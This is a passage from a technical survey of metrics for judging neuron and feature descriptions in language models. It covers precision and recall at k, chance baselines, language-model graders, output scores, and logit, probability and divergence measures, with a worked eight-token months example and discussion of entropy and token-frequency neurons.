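For k = 4, the top tokens in the change ranking are "March", "April", "June" and "Paris". Two of these are named tokens and three are months, so precision is 2/4 and category precision is 3/4. The top four tokens in the final ranking are "the", "a", "March" and "his", so both scores are 1/4.

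Before the boost, the first four tokens were "the", "a", "his" and "May", which gives a precision of 0 and a category precision of 1/4. The boost raised the logit of every month, and "March" overtook "his" and "May", pushing "May" out of the first four. Precision therefore rose to 1/4, but category precision stayed at 1/4.

The same thing can happen with ablation. Suppose on another prompt with the same starting logits, ablating the neuron lowers "March" by 1.5, "April" by 1.4, "Paris" by 1.2, "June" by 1.0 and "May" by 0.5. The four tokens that fall most again give 2/4 and 3/4. The top four tokens in the final ranking are the same as before the ablation, because "March" and "April" were already outside the top four.

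The change ranking is therefore better for finding which tokens a neuron affects, while the final ranking shows whether that effect is large enough to matter on the prompt. If a neuron raised the probability of every month name from one in a billion to one in ten million, its change ranking might be perfect, but the model would still almost never produce a month. In a large vocabulary, the top of the change ranking may be mostly such unlikely tokens, especially when a strong boost flattens all the logits.

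Both scores also depend on k. In the change ranking, both are 1 at k = 2, but at k = 5 precision is 2/5 and category precision is 4/5. A researcher who chose k after seeing the list could report a perfect result. Fixing k in advance prevents this, and reporting the scores at several values of k shows how quickly they fall.

### Chance, ceiling and lift

If the order of the tokens were random, the expected precision would be the size of the set divided by the size of the vocabulary:

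chance = |*P*| / |*V*|

For category precision, |*C*| replaces |*P*|. There is also a ceiling. When k is larger than the set, some of the first k tokens must lie outside it, so the highest possible score is

ceiling = min(k, |*P*|) / k

Lift is precision divided by chance, or how many times higher the precision is than expected from a random order. The table lists these values for the months example at k = 4.

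| | Named tokens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Ceiling | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Final ranking before the boost | 0 | 1/4 |
| Final ranking after the boost | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Change ranking | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Lift in the change ranking | 2 | 1.5 |

The change ranking's precision of 2/4 is the highest possible score, since only two tokens were named. The category precision of 3/4 is higher, but it is only 1.5 times the average for a random order.

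Chance is this high only because the vocabulary has eight tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier has 151,936 tokens. If each of the 12 months had four single-token spellings, the category would have 48 members and chance would be about 0.03%. Three months among the first four tokens would then give a lift of about 2,400.

Such figures can make weak evidence look overwhelming because the formula for chance treats tokens as independent draws. Related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a neuron that raises one month will usually raise others. A random neuron should rarely promote months, but when it does, it may well promote five or six at once. The average score over many random neurons could still be close to 0.03%, but high individual scores would be much more common than the formula implies.

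For the final ranking, the unboosted ranking on the same prompt is a better baseline than a random order, because words such as "the" are near the top on many prompts whatever the neuron does. The change ranking has no unboosted baseline, since every change is zero without an intervention, but it can be compared with the change ranking for a different neuron boosted by a similar amount.

Lifts are not comparable between sets of different sizes. With k = 10 and a vocabulary of 150,000, the maximum lift is 15,000 for a set of ten tokens but only 75 for a set of 2,000. Reporting the precision, the chance level and the ceiling separately avoids this problem.

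### Averaging over prompts and neurons

Researchers can score each prompt separately and average the scores, or average each token's change in logit over all prompts and rank the tokens once. Gur-Arieh's TokenChange method uses the second approach to find the tokens that a component affects.

Averaging the changes before computing precision can give a very different result from averaging the per-prompt scores. Suppose a boost raises "March" by 1 on each of three prompts, and on each prompt also raises a different unrelated token by 1.5. With k = 1, precision is 0 on every prompt, so the average score is 0. But the average change is 1 for "March" and 0.5 for each of the other tokens, so ranking the averages gives a precision of 1. Averaging the changes first picks out effects that are consistent across prompts, while averaging the scores shows what happens on a typical prompt and stops one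 prompt with unusually large changes from deciding the result.

An early study of steering, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), ranked averages slightly differently. The researchers ran a model with and without a wedding-related steering vector on 500 web documents, about 500,000 tokens in all. They recorded the log-probability of each token that actually came next, then averaged the change for each distinct token with more than 20 occurrences. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly related to weddings, while those whose probability fell most had no obvious theme and changed much less.

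The researchers inspected the list by eye and did not calculate a precision. Their requirement that a token occur a minimum number of times is still useful, because a rare token's average can be extreme by chance. Ranking the whole vocabulary at every position avoids this problem because every token has the same number of measurements.

Averages over neurons can also mislead. If one neuron has three named tokens, all in its first ten, and another has 50, with six in its first ten, their precisions at 10 are 0.3 and 0.6, although the first neuron could not have scored higher. Dividing each score by the highest score possible for that neuron gives 1 and 0.6. Averaging the lifts has the opposite problem. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the lifts are 15,000 and 1,800, so the first neuron dominates the average.

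A mean precision of 0.1 over 100 neurons could occur because ten neurons matched their descriptions perfectly and the other 90 not at all, or because every neuron had one hit in its first ten tokens. The descriptions' reliability differs greatly between these cases, so papers should also report the spread of the scores.

### Why precision needs recall

Precision does not measure how much of the predicted set the neuron affects. Recall does:

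recall at k = (number of the first k tokens that are in *P*) / |*P*|

In the months example, the change ranking at k = 4 has a recall of 2/2 for the named tokens and 3/4 for the category. The final ranking after the boost has values of 1/2 and 1/4.

Suppose a neuron's description is "promotes capital cities", and the researchers list 40 capitals. The first four tokens in the change ranking are "Rome", "Madrid", "Lisbon" and "Athens", so precision at 4 is 1. But only two more capitals appear among the first 40 tokens, alongside words such as "Spain" and "Sicily", so precision and recall at 40 are both 6/40, or 15%. The neuron seems to promote places in southern Europe, so the description is too broad because it includes capitals elsewhere, and too narrow because it leaves out southern European places that aren't capitals. Researchers who measured precision only at a small k would have missed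 both errors.

Setting k to the size of the named set, as in this example, makes precision and recall equal and raises the maximum possible score to 1. For a large category, this may require hundreds of tokens, and the changes far down the list may be too small to distinguish from noise.

Precision and recall can also describe when a component promotes a token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies how language models choose the right number of closing brackets in code. Recall measures whether a component promotes the correct token when that token is the answer, and precision measures whether it promotes the token only then. The researchers tested attention heads and MLP neurons on datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In CodeLlama 7B and GPT-2 small, most components scored low on both measures. A few had high recall, but none had high precision.

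A component that promoted a closing bracket on every input would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on such a dataset. Its precision at 1 over the vocabulary would be 1 if the bracket were always the token it promoted most. A neuron can therefore promote exactly the tokens its description predicts, but do so on many prompts where the description gives no reason to expect it.

### Judging which tokens belong

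Precision at k needs no judge once the researchers have named the tokens, but category precision requires a person or program to decide whether each token belongs to the category.

A word list is the easiest method to repeat. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) looks for features that make a model favour Hindi or Spanish, and treats each language's tokens as a fixed set. It pushes one feature at a time and measures how far the logits shift towards the target set. Hindi tokens are mostly easy to recognise by their script, but anyone making a Spanish list must decide whether to include words such as "no" and "animal", which are also English. Lists of months have a similar problem with "May" and "March". If a boost made the model more likely to begin a question with "May I", it would count as a hit for months.

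Software can also assign the categories. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) studied single coordinates of the residual stream. For each coordinate, they took the 100 tokens in a dataset that most activated it and classified them with named entity recognition, which tags words by type. These are input tokens, so the result describes what activates the coordinate rather than what it promotes.

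In Gemma 2 2B, 53% of one coordinate's 100 tokens were mathematical terms on school mathematics questions, and 84% were biological terms on a biology dataset. Roh and colleagues conclude that the coordinate responds to whatever the subject is. But biology questions contain many biological terms, so the chance level is the share of such terms in the text, which is much higher than their share of the vocabulary. Another coordinate had 73% biological terms on the biology questions but 54% general words on the mathematics questions, so its score as a "biology" coordinate depends on the text used.

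Human raters can handle odd cases better than a list, but they are slow. Three people rating 20 tokens for each of 200 neurons would make 12,000 judgements. Takahashi and colleagues labelled coordinates by hand after narrowing them down with token entropy, which is low when a coordinate is active on only a few different tokens. Entropy depends only on how the activations are spread over the tokens, so it is the same for the names of the twelve months as for twelve unrelated words with the same activations. Someone still has to judge what the words mean to find a common theme.

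### A language model as grader

A language model can grade thousands of tokens cheaply, but its answers may vary from run to run. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a detailed example of how to handle this variation. The study compares models before and after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Here, each dataset covers a single narrow subject, such as false tips for baking cakes. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens of unrelated text and converted each average into a list of tokens. They then calculated token relevance, the share of the first 20 tokens in the list that were relevant to the training subject. This is a category precision at 20, although the list describes a difference between two models, not the effect of a neuron.

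The grader, GPT-5 mini, received a description of the training objective and the most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English tokens. It graded each list three times, with the tokens in a different order each time. A token counted as relevant only if all three runs marked it relevant.

Requiring all three votes makes the score strict. Suppose the runs are independent, and the grader accepts a clear member of the category 95% of the time, a doubtful token 50% of the time and an irrelevant one 5% of the time. The chances of passing all three runs are then 86%, 12.5% and about 0.01%, compared with 99%, 50% and 0.7% under a majority vote. The unanimous rule therefore removes most accidental hits but also rejects about one clear member in seven.

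Repeating the grading helps only with errors that vary between runs. If the grader consistently misapplies the category, it will make the same mistake all three times. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini accepted the most tokens and Claude Haiku the fewest. Agreement among the three graders, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With every grader, the difference between the two models gave many more relevant tokens than the activations of either model alone, so this comparison was more reliable than any single percentage.

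The study reports the highest share among the five positions, which raises both the result and the baselines. When the team repeated the test on models with ordinary chat training, almost nothing stood out except in Qwen3 1.7B. That result came from one position, where the grader had accepted seven Chinese phrases with meanings such as "under the condition", and the other positions had no relevant tokens.

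### Fragments and broad categories

Many tokens are parts of words, and whether they fit a category depends on how the grader completes them. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) lists 137 tokens that an adjusted model favours on mathematical problems, with a note on why each might appear in a correct solution. The note for "ector" gives "vector", "bisector" and "sector", and the one for "aring" gives "squaring". These readings are reasonable, but "ector" also ends "director" and "collector", and "aring" ends "sharing" and "comparing". A grader who expects mathematical tokens will probably think of the mathematical words first.

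Researchers can also mix in tokens from an unrelated neuron's list without telling the grader which tokens came from which list. If the grader also accepts "ector" as mathematical when it comes from the unrelated neuron's list, the fragment is weak evidence for either neuron.

The same list shows a limitation of counting. When the tokens were sorted into families, the average score was 1.66 for strings that end an answer and 0.004 for numbers. Precision at k would count a token from either family as one hit, although the averages differ by a factor of about 400.

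Broad categories cause a different error, because almost any list will contain some members. In the chat-training test, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used only a generic description of the training, since the researchers did not have the real data. For Llama 3.2 1B, the grader accepted "#", "package", "import" and "def", which are common in code, and the researchers classed these as false positives. They also left one of their specially trained models out of the main token results because many coding tokens inflated its score.

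The chance rate is hard to calculate for a category such as "words related to time", because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can estimate it by giving the grader 1,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. If the grader accepts 30, the chance rate is about 3%, and six hits in a list of 20 is a lift of about 10. If it accepts 300, six hits is about the number expected by chance.

### The output score of Arad and colleagues

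Two published scores for sparse autoencoder features are closely related to precision at k. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) wanted to find features useful for steering a model towards a concept. Their predicted set is the top 20 tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection.

They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature. They then find the predicted token that ranks highest in the model's output. If its rank is *r* and its probability is *p*, the rank-weighted probability is

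*W* = (1 − *r* / |*V*|) × *p*

The output score is *W* after the boost minus *W* before it. Since *W* is close to zero on a neutral prompt, the researchers can skip the unboosted run.

In the months example, the highest-ranked named token is "March" both before and after the boost. Its rank improves from 5 to 3 and its probability rises from 1.2% to 11.4%, so the score is 0.625 × 0.114 − 0.375 × 0.012, or about 0.07. The increase for "April" does not affect the score.

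With a real model's vocabulary, the rank has almost no effect on the score. The Gemma 2 models in the study have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its weight. The output score therefore nearly equals the increase in probability of a single token. It can be close to 1 even if the feature promotes only one of its 20 predicted tokens, in which case precision at 20 in the final ranking could be as low as 5%.

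The "hair" feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. Its top five predicted tokens were all spellings of "hair" or "hairs". With a suitable boost to the feature, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 had spellings of "primary" as its top five tokens but scored only 0.000005. With a strong boost, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The low score was accurate for the predicted tokens, but the feature still had a recognisable effect on the output.

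Arad and colleagues calculated the score for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and much higher in the last third. They also calculated an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are among the same 20 tokens. This score was high in early layers and low in late ones, and few features scored high on both scores.

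The output score was tested as a predictor of steering by generating 50 short texts per feature and counting how many of the 20 tokens appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. Within the later layers alone, selecting by output score raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the score does more than identify late features.

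This test uses the same 20 tokens as the score, so some agreement is unsurprising. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent because a language model judges whether the text expresses a given concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. On Gemma 2 9B, features with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. The claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing these results with the published AxBench results for sparse autoencoders, which were 0.191 and 0.140.

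But the team's own unfiltered features had already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter improved on these scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The rest of the difference must come from other changes to the procedure. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

### DAFI and the problem of vague labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a score closer to category precision. Their system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are related. It tests and revises these descriptions for up to ten rounds.

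The first version of its output score took the ten tokens whose logits rose most and calculated the share that fitted the description. This is category precision at 10 in the change ranking. Liu and colleagues call it recall because they treat the promoted tokens as the set a description should cover. They found the score easy to game, since a broad enough description fits every token on the list.

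The second version used the 30 tokens whose logits rose most, and a description lost points if it also fitted tokens whose logits had fallen. The third version kept this penalty and adjusted the strength of the intervention for each feature, because the same setting changed logits by very different amounts across features and layers.

To calculate the current score, a language model first marks which of the 30 most promoted and 30 most suppressed tokens fit the description. Let *R* be the total rise of all the promoted tokens in the list, *R*<sub>fit</sub> the rise of those that fit, and *F*<sub>fit</sub> the fall of the suppressed tokens that fit. Then

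output score = (*R*<sub>fit</sub> − *F*<sub>fit</sub>) / *R*

A description passes if it scores at least 0.5. In the months example, the total rise is 9.2 and the months account for 7.7 of it, so "months" scores 0.84. "Capitalised words" also fits "Paris", so it scores 1. If the vocabulary also contained "Monday" and the boost lowered its logit by 3, "capitalised words" would drop to 0.67, while "months" would stay at 0.84.

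The penalty misses some bad descriptions. "Months or cities" would score 1 in the same example, because it includes "Paris" and excludes "Monday". An agent that revises its description after seeing the token list can keep adding such exceptions until the description fits the list.

In the main comparison, on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's descriptions had an average output score of 0.667, compared with 0.278 for TokenChange. The gap was largest in layer 0 (0.637 against 0.108) and smallest in layer 24 (0.733 against 0.461). Part of DAFI's lead may come from fitting the score, because DAFI used it as feedback while writing its descriptions and TokenChange did not. The choice of grader seems to matter less, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87.1% of decisions about whether an output description passed.

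The precision score also depends on the choice of category. One feature in layer 12 is active on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". A strict grader might reject all three tokens as "tourism words" and a lenient one might accept them, but both would accept them as "holiday destinations". Of the 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, 70.7% had descriptions that expressed different concepts, so a category taken from the activating text will often be the wrong one to score.

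Liu and colleagues also used the AxBench benchmark to compare two ways of choosing features for steering, DAFI and the output score of Arad and colleagues. They tested 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and measured steering quality at different levels of selectiveness. DAFI's overall result was 30.5% better than the output score's and 23.2% better than with no selection. By these figures, choosing features by output score was about 6% worse than not selecting at all.

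The two studies differ in model size, judge, instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength, so Liu's team do not think their result refutes the earlier one. They suggest that model size may explain part of the difference. In the smaller model, features with high output scores were less likely to produce fluent text that followed the instruction, and boosts by a factor of 3 or more mostly produced repeated tokens. A feature can have a high output score even if boosting it makes the model repeat one predicted token, because the score depends on how likely that token becomes and not on whether the text makes sense.

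## Probability-change measures of specificity compared with rankings

Precision at k counts the predicted tokens near the top of a ranking but does not measure how much their probabilities changed. Researchers use measures of probability change to judge specificity, the degree to which an intervention affects only the predicted tokens or behaviour. Rankings and probability-change measures fail in different cases, so a neuron can score well on one and badly on the other.

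### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

Write *p*<sub>t</sub> and ℓ<sub>t</sub> for a token's probability and logit before the intervention, and *p*′<sub>t</sub> and ℓ′<sub>t</sub> for the same quantities afterwards. The three basic measures are

change in probability = *p*′<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>

change in log-probability = log *p*′<sub>t</sub> − log *p*<sub>t</sub>

change in logit difference = (ℓ′<sub>t</sub> − ℓ′<sub>r</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − ℓ<sub>r</sub>)

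where log is the natural logarithm and *r* is a reference token, such as a wrong answer to the same question. The table applies them to the boosted month neuron from the eight-token example.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Change in points | Change in log-probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 63.0% | 51.0% | −12.0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| a | 23.2% | 18.8% | −4.4 | −0.21 | 0 |
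| his | 8.5% | 6.9% | −1.6 | −0.21 | 0 |
| May | 3.1% | 5.7% | +2.5 | +0.59 | +0.8 |
| March | 1.2% | 11.4% | +10.2 | +2.29 | +2.5 |
| April | 0.4% | 3.8% | +3.4 | +2.19 | +2.4 |
| Paris | 0.4% | 1.5% | +1.1 | +1.29 | +1.5 |
| June | 0.2% | 0.9% | +0.8 | +1.79 | +2.0 |

The boost raises the total probability of the four months from 4.9% to 21.8%. It doesn't change the logit of "the", but the probability of "the" falls by 12 percentage points because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the neuron suppresses "the".

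A logit difference isn't affected by this competition. The difference between "the" and "a" is the same before and after the boost, as it should be for tokens whose logits the neuron doesn't change. But the result depends on the reference token. The logit of "March" rises by 2.5 relative to "his" and only 1.0 relative to "Paris". The whole change can even come from the reference. If an ablation lowered the logit of "Paris" by 2 and didn't change that of "March", the difference would still rise by 2.

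The softmax formula explains why changes in log-probability and logit put tokens in the same order on a single prompt. It gives log *p*<sub>t</sub> = ℓ<sub>t</sub> − log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *e* to the power of each logit. Subtracting the value before the intervention from the value after it gives

change in log-probability = change in logit − log(*Z*′/*Z*)

The last term contains no *t*, so it is the same for every token (0.21 in the table) and cannot affect the order.

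The change in raw probability can give a different order, because

change in probability = *p*<sub>t</sub> × (*e*<sup>change in log-probability</sup> − 1)

and *p*<sub>t</sub> differs between tokens. The logit of "June" rises by 2.0 and that of "May" by 0.8, but "May" starts out 20 times as likely, so it gains 2.5 points to June's 0.8. Raw probability therefore favours tokens that were already fairly likely, up to the point where they run out of room.

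Ranking tokens by logit change or by log-probability change still gives the same order after averaging over prompts, provided that researchers measure every token on every prompt, because the subtracted normalization terms then have the same average for every token. The rankings can differ when different tokens are measured at different positions. In the wedding-vector experiment described earlier, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* recorded only the log-probability of the token that came next, so each token's average contained its own set of subtracted terms. A ranking by average logit change from the same data could have been different.

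### The ratio of on-target to off-target change

To turn these changes into a measure of specificity, researchers can compare the predicted tokens with all the others:

specificity ratio = average size of change, predicted tokens / average size of change, other tokens

Raw probabilities are a poor choice here because they must sum to 1. The months gain 16.9 percentage points in total, so the other tokens must lose a net 16.9. If every predicted token rises, the total absolute change among the other tokens is at least as large as the total among the predicted ones, so the ratio of the totals can never exceed 1, however specific the neuron is. The ratio of the averages cannot exceed the number of other tokens divided by the number of predicted ones, which is about 3,100 for 48 month tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000. Any intervention that raised every month and lowered every other token would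 reach that limit, even if the months gained only a millionth of a point.

Logits have no such ceiling, which creates the opposite problem. In the months example, the average change is 1.925 for months and 0.375 for the rest, a ratio of 5.1. All of the off-target change comes from "Paris". If "Paris" had risen by 0.01 instead of 1.5, the ratio would be 770, and if it hadn't moved, the ratio would be infinite. A neuron that raised each month's logit by 0.001 and changed nothing else would also have an infinite ratio, even though it had no visible effect on the output.

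Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the ratio from growing without bound as the denominator approaches zero, but weak neurons' scores then depend heavily on the constant chosen. With a constant of 0.1, the original ratio becomes 4.1, the ratio of 770 becomes 19, and the score of the neuron with no visible effect drops to 0.01. With a constant of 0.00001, that neuron would score 100, well above the month neuron.

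A ratio of logits can also change when the probabilities do not. Adding 1 to every logit would lower the ratio from 5.1 to 2.1 but leave all the probabilities the same. Before analysing a model, Stolfo and colleagues subtract the vocabulary average from the unembedding matrix, which removes any constant shared by all the logits.

Subtracting the two averages is safer than dividing them. The months' logits rise by an average of 1.925 − 0.375 = 1.55 more than the others, and this difference doesn't become huge when the off-target average is near zero or change when every logit shifts by the same amount. Off-target changes can still cancel out, for instance if one unrelated token's logit rises by 3 and another's falls by 3, so the average size of the off-target changes should be reported with the difference.

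### Divergence over the whole distribution

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence combines the changes in all tokens into one number:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p*′<sub>t</sub> × log(*p*′<sub>t</sub> / *p*<sub>t</sub>)

This measure is zero if the intervention changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. For the boosted month neuron, it is 0.25. Because it needs no list of predicted tokens, it can reveal side effects that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed or in which direction.

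Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) used both a logit difference and a divergence in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They trained multipliers for whole activation vectors in GPT-2 models, rather than for single neurons. One task gave the model a false statement and then a question about it, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". An intervention counted as effective if it put "Berlin" ahead of "Paris", and behind it when the researchers reversed the sign. It counted as faithful if it left the predictions for other tokens unchanged, measured by the divergence from the original output.

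Stoehr's team expected effectiveness and faithfulness to conflict and searched for settings that gave the best compromises. Interventions that were very effective on the training prompts tended to be less faithful on new ones, which the team read as a sign of overfitting. But some of the conflict comes from how faithfulness is scored, because the divergence includes the two answer tokens. If an intervention swaps the probabilities of a 60% answer and a 20% answer and leaves every other token unchanged, the divergence is 0.44. This intervention is perfectly faithful by the team's own description, but their score penalises it.

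Leaving out the predicted tokens solves this. The researcher rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one, both before and after the intervention, and computes the divergence between the two distributions. For the boosted month neuron, this off-target divergence is 0.014, almost all of it due to "Paris". Competition from the months does not affect it, because the probabilities of "the", "a" and "his" all shrink by the same factor.

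### When every logit shrinks

Suppose an intervention halves all eight original logits instead of boosting the month neuron. This flattens the distribution without singling out months. The probability of "the" drops from 63% to 39%, and that of the months rises from 4.9% to 19.3%, nearly as much as with the boost.

Halving the logits doesn't change the final ranking. The change ranking is more troubling, because its top four tokens are the same as after the boost. "June" had a logit of 0, so it loses nothing, while "April" and "Paris" lose 0.5 each, "March" loses 1, and "the" loses 3. The top four are therefore "June", "April", "Paris" and "March". Category precision at 4 is again 3/4, and precision for the two named months is again 2/4.

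| Measure | Boosted month neuron | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of months (4.9% before) | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| Category precision at 4, final ranking | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Category precision at 4, change ranking | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average logit change, months minus others | +1.55 | +1.25 |
| Divergence, all tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Divergence, non-months only | 0.014 | 0.117 |
| Logit change of "April" minus that of "Paris" | +0.9 | 0 |

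Most of these scores don't distinguish the two interventions. The months score well after the halving because most of them were unlikely to begin with, and unlikely tokens gain most when a distribution flattens. Any other category of unlikely words, such as "names of rivers" or "words for kitchen tools", would also score well.

The last two rows distinguish a month neuron from flattening. A month neuron barely changes the relative probabilities of non-month tokens, while flattening changes relative probabilities throughout the distribution. "April" and "Paris" also started with the same logit, so flattening must affect them equally, and only an effect that depends on which tokens they are can change them by different amounts. A ranking of tokens by probability change should therefore include comparison tokens. For each predicted token, researchers can pick several unrelated tokens that had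 about the same probability before the intervention and test whether the predicted token's probability changed more.

If exact matches are scarce, a fitted line can replace them. A line fitted only to the four non-months, with logit change plotted against starting logit, gives the expected change at any starting logit. After the boost, "March" exceeds the expected change by 1.48, "April" by 1.06, "June" by 0.34 and "May" by 0.10. After the halving, all four months lie exactly on the line. Four tokens are far too few for a reliable fit, and "Paris" largely determines the slope, but a real vocabulary would provide thousands of tokens.

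Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku experiment had a comparison of this kind built in, since it followed a second correct move on the same board.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. Halving the logits in the example raises it from 1.06 to 1.66. Some neurons in real models flatten or sharpen the whole distribution in this way. The entropy neurons introduced earlier raise entropy by increasing the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks the logits together.

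Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons from their weights. For each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, they computed the variance of the cosine similarities between its output vector and every token's unembedding vector. A low variance means that the neuron changes all the logits by almost the same amount, which softmax cancels. A few neurons combined a low variance with an unusually long output vector. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector that apparently has little direct effect on token probabilities probably has some other use.

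They used singular value decomposition to see where these neurons write. It splits the unembedding matrix's input space into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix acts on each. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the strengths drop almost to zero at about the 755th. The model can therefore write along roughly a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along these.

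Stolfo's team mean-ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B one at a time on 4,000 tokens of text, and compared how much each ablation changed the entropy with how often it changed the model's top token. Ablating the entropy neurons changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token, so a test based on precision at 1 would have detected almost no effect.

Researchers tested neuron 2,378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each repeated so that the model could predict the second copy with great confidence. During the second copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Capping it on ordinary web text slightly improved predictions that were already right but greatly increased the loss on confident mistakes. Capping two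 other neurons in the group raised entropy slightly.

The strength of the mechanism varies by model. Stolfo's team calculated how much of each neuron's effect on the loss disappears when they hold the final divisor fixed. For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect goes directly through the logits, so pure flattening describes it less well.

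Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by fixing the divisor. They replaced the normalisation steps in GPT-2 medium one at a time with division by a fixed number, training the model briefly after each replacement to keep it working. They then mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons on 1,000 passages. Every ablation increased the loss in the original model. The effect disappeared in the model with fixed divisors, as expected if these neurons act only through the divisor. A control model with the same extra training but ordinary normalisation also showed a much smaller effect than the original, so the training explains part of the drop but not why the effect disappeared entirely.

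In the same work, Baroni's team computed each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small twice, once with the divisor held fixed and once with the divisor recomputed after removing the head. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. When researchers calculate logit changes from weights instead of measuring them in a full run, they can miss a lot of flattening.

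*INTRYGUE* (2026) later found the same effect on entropy when models answered questions about a passage. Mean-ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. Entropy neurons can also affect which token ranks first. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gave models passages that contradicted facts they had learned in training, and removing the entropy neurons switched some answers from the learned fact to the passage. In Phi-1.5, the overall number of switches was in the top 1% of results from 100 random sets of the same size. The shift towards the passage was small, from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama 3 8B. Shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change the top answer, so these neurons must do more than rescale the logits.

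### Token-frequency neurons

Other neurons shift the whole vocabulary according to how common each token is. Let *f*<sub>t</sub> be a token's share of the training text. Stolfo and colleagues define a frequency direction with one entry per token:

*v*<sub>t</sub> = log *f*<sub>t</sub> − average of log *f* over the vocabulary

Adding a multiple of *v* to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. The researchers call neurons that act mainly along this direction token-frequency neurons. They looked for these neurons in Pythia 410M because its training text is public and they could count the tokens in it.

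Their ablation has an extra step. They mean-ablate a neuron, which changes the logits from ℓ to ℓ′, and then restore the part of the logits that lies along *v*:

restored logits = ℓ′ + [(ℓ · *v* − ℓ′ · *v*) / |*v*|²] × *v*

For five selected neurons, restoring this one direction undid much of the damage to the loss, which means the neurons were acting through token frequency. Like holding the divisor fixed for entropy neurons, this design blocks one suspected route and measures the effect that remains.

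Raising the activation of neuron 417 in layer 23 brings the model's output closer to the plain frequencies of the tokens and makes the model less confident. The neuron's output vector promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, although one would expect the reverse from a neuron with this effect. Stolfo's team explain this by a bias in the model, which on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. Suppressing those tokens therefore moves the output towards the true frequencies.

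Such a neuron could easily receive a false description. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 × *v* from the logits, and "the" is 600 times as common as "June". The logit for "June" then rises by 0.3 × log 600 ≈ 1.9 relative to the logit for "the", and rarer words gain more. Rare tokens would fill the top of the change ranking, so a description such as "surnames" or "chemical terms" might score well.

Matching tokens by their probability on the prompt does not guard against this. After "The month after May is", the model should give "June" a very high probability, although "June" is uncommon in general text. Flattening would lower that probability, and a neuron that promotes rare words would raise it. Comparison tokens should therefore match the predicted ones in starting probability on the prompt and in overall frequency. The rarest tokens should be left out. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which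 ablates last-layer neurons to find those that most affect the loss on rare tokens, excluded the extreme tail of the frequency distribution because tokens there behaved inconsistently.

### Real shifts that leave the top of the list alone

Rankings can also fail to show a real, specific change. If the researcher boosts the month neuron half as strongly, so that every logit change in the example is half as large, the months' total probability roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.9%. But the first four tokens in the final ranking are still "the", "a", "his" and "May", in that order, so precision at 4 is still 0 and category precision is still 1/4, the same as without the boost.

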